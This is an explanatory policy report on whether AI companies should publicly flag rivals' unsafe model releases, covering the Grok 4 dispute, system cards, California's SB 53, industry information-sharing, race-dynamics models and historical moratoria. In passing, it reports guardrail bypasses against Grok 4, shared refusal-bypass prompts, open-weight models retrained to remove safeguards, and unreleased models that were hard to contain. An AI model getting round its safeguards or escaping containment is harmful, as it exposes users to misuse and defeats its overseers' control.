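# Whether AI Companies Should Publicly Flag Rivals' Risky Releases, and Industry Norms of Restraint

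## What it means to flag a rival's release or hold back one's own

In July 2025 Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Grok 4, a new AI model that Elon Musk's company xAI had launched without publishing anything about its safety tests. Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about it because he worked at a competitor, but "it's not about competition", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

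A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for the same customers, and their staff are among the few people who can judge whether a rival has tested a model properly. When should a company speak about a rival's release, and which releases should every company, including the critic, hold back?

To flag a release is to state that a named rival's model is unsafe or breaks a stated standard. Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing a release because of its risks, at some commercial cost; a company that postpones a model because the product is unfinished has not shown any. The two questions belong together because one company's conduct affects what the others think they can afford. The research institute GovAI looked at companies that judge their own risks against those their competitors already run. In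 GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the worry is that a single defector could lead many companies to weaken their safeguards at once, or that standards could slip in steps too small for anyone to notice. (Safeguards are whatever reduces harm from a model: refusals, misuse detection, limits on access, protection against theft.)

### Kinds of release

A release makes a model usable outside the team that built it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later classifications mostly follow it. The four steps that matter most in disputes between companies are internal use, access for selected customers, public access, and downloadable weights.

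Before a company releases a model, its own staff use it, increasingly to automate AI research, and outsiders see very little of this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose what such models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge, either in public documents or in private reports to regulators. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal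 tests. Some insiders would reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others would stop training new ones.

Next, a developer can give the model to a few selected customers or testers and expand access in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the purpose of staging is to find malfunctions and vulnerabilities before the model is widely available.

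With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The model stays on machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix the model for every user at once, or withdraw it. After launching Grok 4, for example, xAI found that the model would search for what Musk had said on a topic when users asked for its opinion, and the company changed the model's instructions within days.

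A developer loses that freedom once it makes a model's weights downloadable. Weights are the numerical parameters that turn a model's inputs into outputs, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misuse, but people who saved the file can keep running it or upload it elsewhere. They can also switch off any filter outside the model and retrain the model to undo its refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. If the developer later publishes a repaired version, nobody has to adopt it. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as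 of December 2025.

Because of this difference, a warning about a hosted model can still do good after launch, but one about open weights must come before publication to stop them spreading. At that point, other companies usually have nothing to test.

Developers of open models can argue against holding back a release on the grounds that similar models already exist, so one more adds little risk. The harm a model makes possible beyond some baseline is usually called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as one reasonable way to assess an open release, but warns that successive increases can compound into a large one even if each is acceptable on its own.

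### System cards and safety frameworks

Much of the criticism between companies concerns paperwork, and two documents come up again and again.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. "Model card" is an older term, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the contents of the two overlap in practice. Researchers and policymakers use the cards to judge how dangerous a new model might be, but a published card may be incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found the technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

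A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Typically, the company commits to taking a certain measure before going further if tests show that a model can do a certain thing. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve published frameworks, by which time twenty companies had made the promise. Critics can use a framework to check whether a company released something it should have held under its own policy, in addition to checking whether the card exists.

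These documents began as voluntary promises, but California has since made some of them compulsory. SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a public transparency report before or when a developer makes a new frontier model available to a third party, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers don't have to publish that report for a model that never leaves the company. For internal use, large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A company covered by the statute can therefore now break the law, as well as industry custom, by failing to produce a document.

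### Where a concern can go

A company that thinks a rival's model is unsafe can raise its concern privately with the rival, with an industry body, with a government, or in public. It can also do several of these in turn.

The simplest way to flag a risky release is to message the rival privately. This gives the rival a chance to repair a flaw before others exploit it and avoids a public quarrel, but the rival can ignore the message. One independent tester tried both publicity and private contact with Grok 4. The tester examined the model on 10 and 11 July 2025, published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), and gave further details to a member of xAI's safety staff on 16 July. By then the model had some simple keyword filters, but they did not stop any of the methods in the post. The tester saw no further change after the conversation, but wrote that the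 same day, so xAI had little time to fix much.

The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry body. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI is not a member. In March 2025 the members agreed to share three kinds of information in confidence: flaws in models, such as prompts that get round their refusals; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. According to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have since exchanged collections of prompts that get round refusals, among other things, and the Forum intends to try the scheme with frontier developers outside its membership.

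This channel seems poorly suited to complaints about a release. It works well for newly discovered flaws, but a complaint that a member is about to launch before finishing its tests does not obviously fit any of the three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, also lists what recipients may do with shared information: improve their own safeguards, design evaluations, or look for weaknesses in their own systems. Public criticism of another member is not on the list, so a company that learned of a problem through the Forum would probably have to keep quiet about it. The brief's reason for such caution is that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear it will bring them penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

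The industry may soon have another route. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned body is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could in principle rule on complaints by one member against another.

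A company can tell a government about a concern in two ways. It can brief an agency informally, at any time and about anything that worries it, or it can file an incident report, which is a formal notice, usually required by law, that something has already gone wrong. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers or members of the public can report a critical safety incident, and it exempts those reports from the state's public records law. A rival could presumably use that channel after an accident. But a planned launch is not an incident, so a company that wanted to warn the government beforehand would have to do so through an informal briefing.

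The last route is to go public through a post, an interview or a published test result. A public warning reaches users, journalists and the rival's staff at once, and it puts far more pressure on the rival than any of the quieter routes. It also reaches people who want to misuse the model, and the speaker cannot take it back.

### Who is speaking, and what they claim

Barak wrote as an individual, as did Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who called the Grok 4 launch "reckless". A researcher's post commits the employer to little, because the company may not have checked it and can disown it. An official statement backs the charge with the company's name and evidence, but it also gives the rival a much better target for a lawsuit or counter-attack. Readers sometimes confuse the two. For example, the headline on Al-Sibai's article attributes the researchers' alarm to "OpenAI and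 Anthropic".

Staff who criticise a rival also have less legal protection than they may realise. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only reports about the developer's own activities, made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect an OpenAI researcher who posts about xAI.

What a speaker claims matters as much as who the speaker is. Anyone can check Barak's claim that "there is no system card" by looking at the company's website. He also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Checking a claim about danger like this takes tests and some judgement about whether the advice would really help anyone do harm. Such claims can also go out of date quickly, because the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards overnight.

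Critics run into trouble when they move from saying that a company published no safety findings to saying that it ran no safety tests. Marks wrote that other companies at least did something to assess safety before launch and documented the findings, and that "xAI does not". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could verify neither his reply nor the accusation. Marks had better grounds for the questions that Nolan (2025) quotes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*: which tests had xAI run, had it done them properly, and did the results call for more safeguards? The missing card justified asking all three without guessing what had happened inside xAI.

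### The arguments for and against speaking in public

The most direct argument for public flagging is that it tells users and governments about a danger they could not have seen themselves, so they can act on it. Flagging can also support industry norms. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which included openness about risk assessments, but a company can break a promise like that without consequence unless somebody objects. Competitors are well placed to object, because few people outside the frontier developers have run serious tests for dangerous capabilities and can recognize a careless one.

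But a company gains when customers lose faith in its rival, so listeners have reason to discount even a true warning. This suspicion already extends to safety talk in general. Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, called what OpenAI and Anthropic say about safety "a big lie" in an interview with VandeHei (2026), published as *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. Sharka competes with both companies, so listeners have reason to discount his claim too.

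Critics can also be wrong, since they see a rival's published documents and product but not its internal tests. A false alarm harms an innocent company and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. The rival may retaliate with accusations of its own, or stop sharing the confidential information that helps everyone fix their models. A public warning can also advertise the capability it is about, which is why the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish some of its safety material. This risk is greatest with open weights, because people who learn of the flaw can keep exploiting it in copies that no developer can fix.

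## Formal models: why competition works against restraint, and what exposure can change

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both remarks and asks why companies that would all prefer to slow down might still fail to. Theorists have built several models of this problem, but none of those below includes a company that publicly criticises a rival, so the lessons for flagging are inferences.

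### Racing teams and cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster that would ruin everyone, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. A team with zero enmity is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

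Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader did much more safety work than its lead allows, the follower would cut its own safety to overtake, accepting the risk. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity halves, the chance falls to 60%. Extra teams raise the risk because the leader then usually has a closer rival. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity do most harm when risk-taking matters more than skill.

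Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about one another. For example, two teams might have full enmity and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. The leader does more safety work than it would without this information only if its lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

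A warning about a rival's AI model often reveals both how strong the model is and how badly the rival tested it. In the formal model, revealing its strength is dangerous because a company that learns of a close competitor may cut its own testing to keep up. A flag that mentions only the missing tests or safeguards carries less of this risk. But the teams in the formal model choose only once and can't respond to each other. When companies interact repeatedly, information also lets them notice that a rival has stopped holding back.

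### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the pressure to hurry. In its model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

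Going slower allows more time for safety knowledge to build up, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. But a slower company also spends longer at each dangerous stage. The "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. When all three companies race, the value of a month is 8.3%, meaning that another month would lower the total by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

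Would a company accept that month? It depends on what the company gives up.

If a common rule slows every company equally, none loses its place, and the only loss comes from waiting longer for the profits. Gan sets this loss at 0.25% a month, so under the rule the companies accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by more than that.

A company that waits alone bears the full loss from waiting but slows only its own third of the industry's hazard, so a month of waiting has to be worth three times as much, or 0.75%, before the company will accept it. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

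Companies also compete for a prize, commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle, bringing it to about 8.3%. Racing companies therefore turn down many months of delay that they would all accept under a common rule.

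In the baseline, racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months, and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would nearly halt capability research, reducing it to 0.06% of computing power. This would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 5.8%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the probability would still be 47%.

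Removing the contest but keeping the hazard externality would make the period last 55 months and the probability 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But removing the contest after the hazard externality closes only the remaining 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to say how much of the gap each one causes.

### One company's restraint, and audits without a speed limit

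Gan also works out what happens if one company slows down and its two rivals respond as they please.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if one company slows | Catastrophe probability if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every company. In the top row, that is a substantial drop of 18 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe. But by Gan's formulas, the company would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. The rivals partly slow down in these cases, but with a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company would make the others speed up.

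The model is also a reason to doubt that audits will slow the race. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Each company still gains as much from arriving early as it did before, so the hurdle for accepting delay does not change. Suppose the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. The companies would use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%, whereas the same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Audits could therefore still reduce risk a lot in this model, though Gan does not model how well the audits work.

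Most flags resemble an audit in this respect. A company that criticises a rival for skipping tests may push the rival to test more, but companies still benefit from releasing first. A flag would weaken the incentive to race only if it reduced that benefit, for example because customers avoided a model released early and untested.

Counterintuitively, in Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan stresses that real publication is delayed, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover the misuse of open weights.

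All these figures rest on assumed inputs. The 75% probability, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of the companies' combined value, that they discount future profits by 3% a year, and that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to produce that research share. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to make companies race this fast, but not whether it is that strong.

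The results change with the inputs. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. If the probability under racing is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed speed. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower. The case for waiting also depends on what the companies learn while they wait. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

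### When progress is hidden

In Gan's model, companies choose one speed and stick to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety work advances at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed. Whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or pace themselves so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

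If the danger is low, pacing cannot last, because either company gains by abandoning it. If the danger is high, the companies can sustain pacing, and both always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, each company will match what it expects the other to do. Whether they pace or race then depends on those expectations, which information about a rival's conduct can change.

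In the next case, a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys a model. A company that breaks the pace can then build a lead before anyone reacts. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, that company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. For an intermediate range of danger, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. A shorter lag doesn't help if the danger is too low to sustain pacing at all, and it isn't needed if the danger is high enough.

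Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee, could shorten the lag. Their example is METR. A rival's flag is a poor substitute because rivals usually learn about a model when it comes out or shortly before, and by then the company that exceeded the pace has already had a head start.

Faster information can also make companies less likely to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies that stop cannot start again, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also suspects that the other may never be willing to stop. When news travels quickly, a company is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of very low trust, each company gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If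 news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both stopping at once is one possible equilibrium. With average delays between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is shorter still. A little more transparency between companies that deeply distrust each other might therefore be worse than none.

### What makes cooperation possible

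*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gives a less mathematical account. A company compares what it expects from developing responsibly with what it expects from cutting corners, given how likely it thinks the others are to behave responsibly. It is more willing to cooperate if it trusts the others, if everyone gains a lot from cooperation, and if everyone loses a lot when all cut corners. It is also more willing if it would lose little by cooperating while others cut corners, and gain little by cutting corners while others cooperate.

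Public criticism can reduce that last gain, and Askell and colleagues list it among the social incentives for responsible development. But they also warn that needlessly adversarial talk can start a spiral in which each company's distrust justifies the other's. Companies may also break an agreement without meaning to, and if the agreement is vague, nobody can be sure whether they have. A flag therefore works best when the breach is clear, as with a missing system card.

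*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers experimental support for some of this. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. Choosing the unsafe option built up a risk for that participant alone, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on what their opponent did, how they themselves had started, their fear of falling behind and their attitude to risk. This suggests that reassurance about rivals could reduce unsafe choices, though people playing a game for small stakes are in a very different position from a company's board. Because the risk was private, the experiment doesn't test how people treat a shared danger.

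Models of this kind can't show whether the real contest has the structure they assume. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It cautions that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, and then disputes that order. It argues that racing may be in no one's interest if it brings enough danger and provokes the opponent to race too. That depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gets, which the models can't determine.

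The models also assume that companies agree on what the danger is, though disputes over releases are often about this. Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's concern the speed of development, whereas this report is mostly about release. A company could hold back an AI model from the public and still race ahead in development by using it internally to speed up its research.

### Exposure and false alarms in a repeated game

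A small repeated game shows how public flags could support restraint or destroy it. The payoffs are invented, so the game is an illustration, not an estimate.

In every period, two companies each decide whether to hold back an unsafe model or release it. If both hold back, each earns R = 3 per period. If both race, each earns P = 1. A company that releases while its rival holds back earns T = 5. Next period's earnings count for d = 0.8 of this period's. An unsafe release has a chance q per period of being discovered, and until it is, the rival keeps holding back. Even if both companies hold back, a false accusation has a chance f per period of ending their restraint. Once restraint ends, both race forever.

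It is easiest to count only what a company earns above the payoff from mutual racing. Restraint brings in R − P each period and survives into the next with probability 1 − f. Cheating brings in T − P each period and survives with probability 1 − q. Adding up all future periods, restraint holds if

(R − P) / (1 − d(1 − f)) ≥ (T − P) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

Without false accusations, the left side is 2/0.2 = 10, and cheating is worth no more than that if q is at least 0.25. With a 10% chance of a false accusation each period, the left side falls to 2/0.28, or about 7.1, because the companies expect restraint to collapse eventually even if no one cheats. Cheating is then worth no more than restraint only if q is at least 0.45.

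For these payoffs, the condition simplifies to q ≥ 0.25 + 2f, so each extra percentage point of false accusations raises the required chance of exposure by two points. Suppose that without flags, an unsafe release has a 20% chance of coming to light, which is too low to sustain restraint. If companies flag each other and raise that chance to 50%, with false accusations at 10%, restraint holds. If false accusations reach 15%, the required chance is 55% and restraint fails. If they exceed 37.5%, restraint fails even when every unsafe release is exposed.

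In the game, a single false accusation ends cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep errors and misunderstandings from starting a cycle of distrust. The best kind of forgiveness in the game would be a check that clears innocent companies before anyone retaliates, because it lowers f without changing q. Forgiving real offences too would make cheating more attractive.

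### Why a rival's word is weak evidence

True accusations help, and false ones do damage, only if people believe them. How much a listener should believe an accusation depends on how much more likely the accuser would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A rival company would attack 90% of unsafe models but also 60% of safe ones, because it wins customers either way. After hearing the accusation, the listener should raise the estimate only to 27%. If outsiders can check the claim and the rival would be embarrassed to be wrong, it might attack only 5% of safe models and still 90% of unsafe ones. The same accusation should then raise the estimate to 82%.

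So evidence that others can check lets listeners test a claim and discourages companies from making claims that would fail the test. A company can also make itself more believable by accepting some harm to itself, for instance by running the same test on its own model and publishing an unflattering result. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making them. A bare assertion that a competitor is reckless comes close to cheap talk, even when the speaker is sincere.

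### When the least cautious company decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in their work on the "unilateralist's curse" that when any one of several actors can do something alone, the group acts more often than it should, even if everyone means well. This is because the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them judges it worthwhile. If five companies could each release the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%.

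*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI development, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The curse is worst with open weights, because a single mistaken release is permanent.

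It also applies to flags. If each of five companies has a 2% chance per period of making a false accusation, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. More watchers also catch more real offences. If each has a 10% chance of exposing an unsafe release, the chance that at least one does is 41%. In the repeated game above, this falls just short of the 44% that restraint would then require. The companies would do better if each checked its suspicions with others before going public, since one company's error would no longer be enough to cause a false alarm. But there may be no time to consult before a planned release of open weights.

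## Historical cases: how scientists and industries restrained hazardous technology

Formal models show what restraint would require, but not whether people achieve it. Biologists, nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and DNA suppliers have all tried to hold back or police hazardous work without being legally required to. The results range from a moratorium that nobody is known to have broken to a pledge that apparently changed very little. Unlike software security researchers, companies in these cases did not routinely expose each other's faults in public.

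### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from the laboratory and infect people. The first warning came privately in 1971, when the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Berg postponed the experiment.

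Three years later, in April 1974, Berg gathered seven other scientists at MIT. The group wrote *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter published in *Science* that July, which asked other researchers to pause some experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the group wanted a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards and work out precautions. The moratorium covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, as Time's *Doomsday* explains.

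Nobody policed the moratorium and many scientists protested against it, yet according to the Library's history, everyone observed it. Several things probably helped. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the signatories included some of the most respected people in the field. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish to get credit, which would have revealed the breach. There was also no biotechnology industry yet with money at stake.

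The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with stronger containment for riskier experiments, though a few experiments still had to wait. Their recommendations, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), became the basis for guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976. The NIH could withdraw funding from a university that broke the guidelines, but companies followed them only by choice. As the years passed without an accident, the NIH relaxed most of the restrictions.

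AI companies' safety frameworks grade precautions in a similar way. But the biologists had to wait only a few months, and they knew what they were waiting for. An AI company that holds back a model often doesn't know when to expect common rules.

### H5N1 influenza

By the end of 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that somebody would copy the method.

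In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop work on transmissible H5N1 for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits and safety precautions to the public, and to let governments and funding agencies review their policies, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013). The issues were more complicated than they had expected, and the pause lasted a year. It ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 of the scientists who had agreed to it declared that work could resume in countries that had dealt with the biosafety questions, as CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports. The United States had not yet done so, and research there stayed on hold, according to HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013).

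The researchers who had paused their H5N1 work also decided when to resume it. Fouchier stressed that all 40 signatories of the original letter had also signed the letter to restart, because they felt the benefits outweighed the risks. But a *Nature* editorial considered it unresolved whether they did, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. Some virologists disliked the pause itself. Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called it an ill-conceived move to quell public concern.

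The pause also came too late to prevent the experiments that had caused the alarm. *Nature* and *Science* published the results in May and June 2012, while the pause was still in force. The US government later imposed its own pause, withholding new funding from October 2014 to December 2017 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

An AI company that paused its work after publishing a model's weights would likewise be too late to contain that model, though it might prevent the next hazard.

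### Nuclear power

Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to keep plants running safely rather than to halt work. INPO has lasted 47 years and still works alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

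The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on companies inspecting one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the method in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then sent about 20 people to each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. One third were permanent inspectors, one third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site.

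INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut down the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

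The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed an executive who called this "management by embarrassment". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the interview and describes an earlier version of the system that worked less well. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Chief executives worried about the consequences, and inspectors began to soften their criticism. INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, credited this change with making discussions more candid.

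INPO relies on private peer pressure rather than public flags, but it can escalate. In the best-known example, at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO's inspectors found that managers were unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives, but the next inspection still found many faults. Finally, an industry panel criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into "early retirement". Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety improved.

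A company that ignored INPO would also have to answer to its insurers and the regulator. Ellis listed insurance rates, which depend partly on INPO's grades, among the reasons INPO works. The nuclear power commentator Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Federal law also gives the companies a reason to watch each other, because if one operator's accident costs more than its own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC does, and INPO notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems.

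The United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned outages became rarer, most of all at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Plants produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, though this measures reliability more than safety. The NRC rated 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

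INPO may deserve only part of the credit. After the accident, the NRC also changed its oversight, a shared research institute helped utilities standardise their procedures, plant operation shifted to fewer and larger companies, and new pricing rules rewarded reliable operation. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison.

### Chemicals

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The following year, Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. The main US trade association made it a condition of membership in the late 1980s.

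The chemical companies wanted to rescue their shared reputation. When Dow Canada polled the public in the early 1980s, people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while those further away tended to judge the chemical industry as a whole (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

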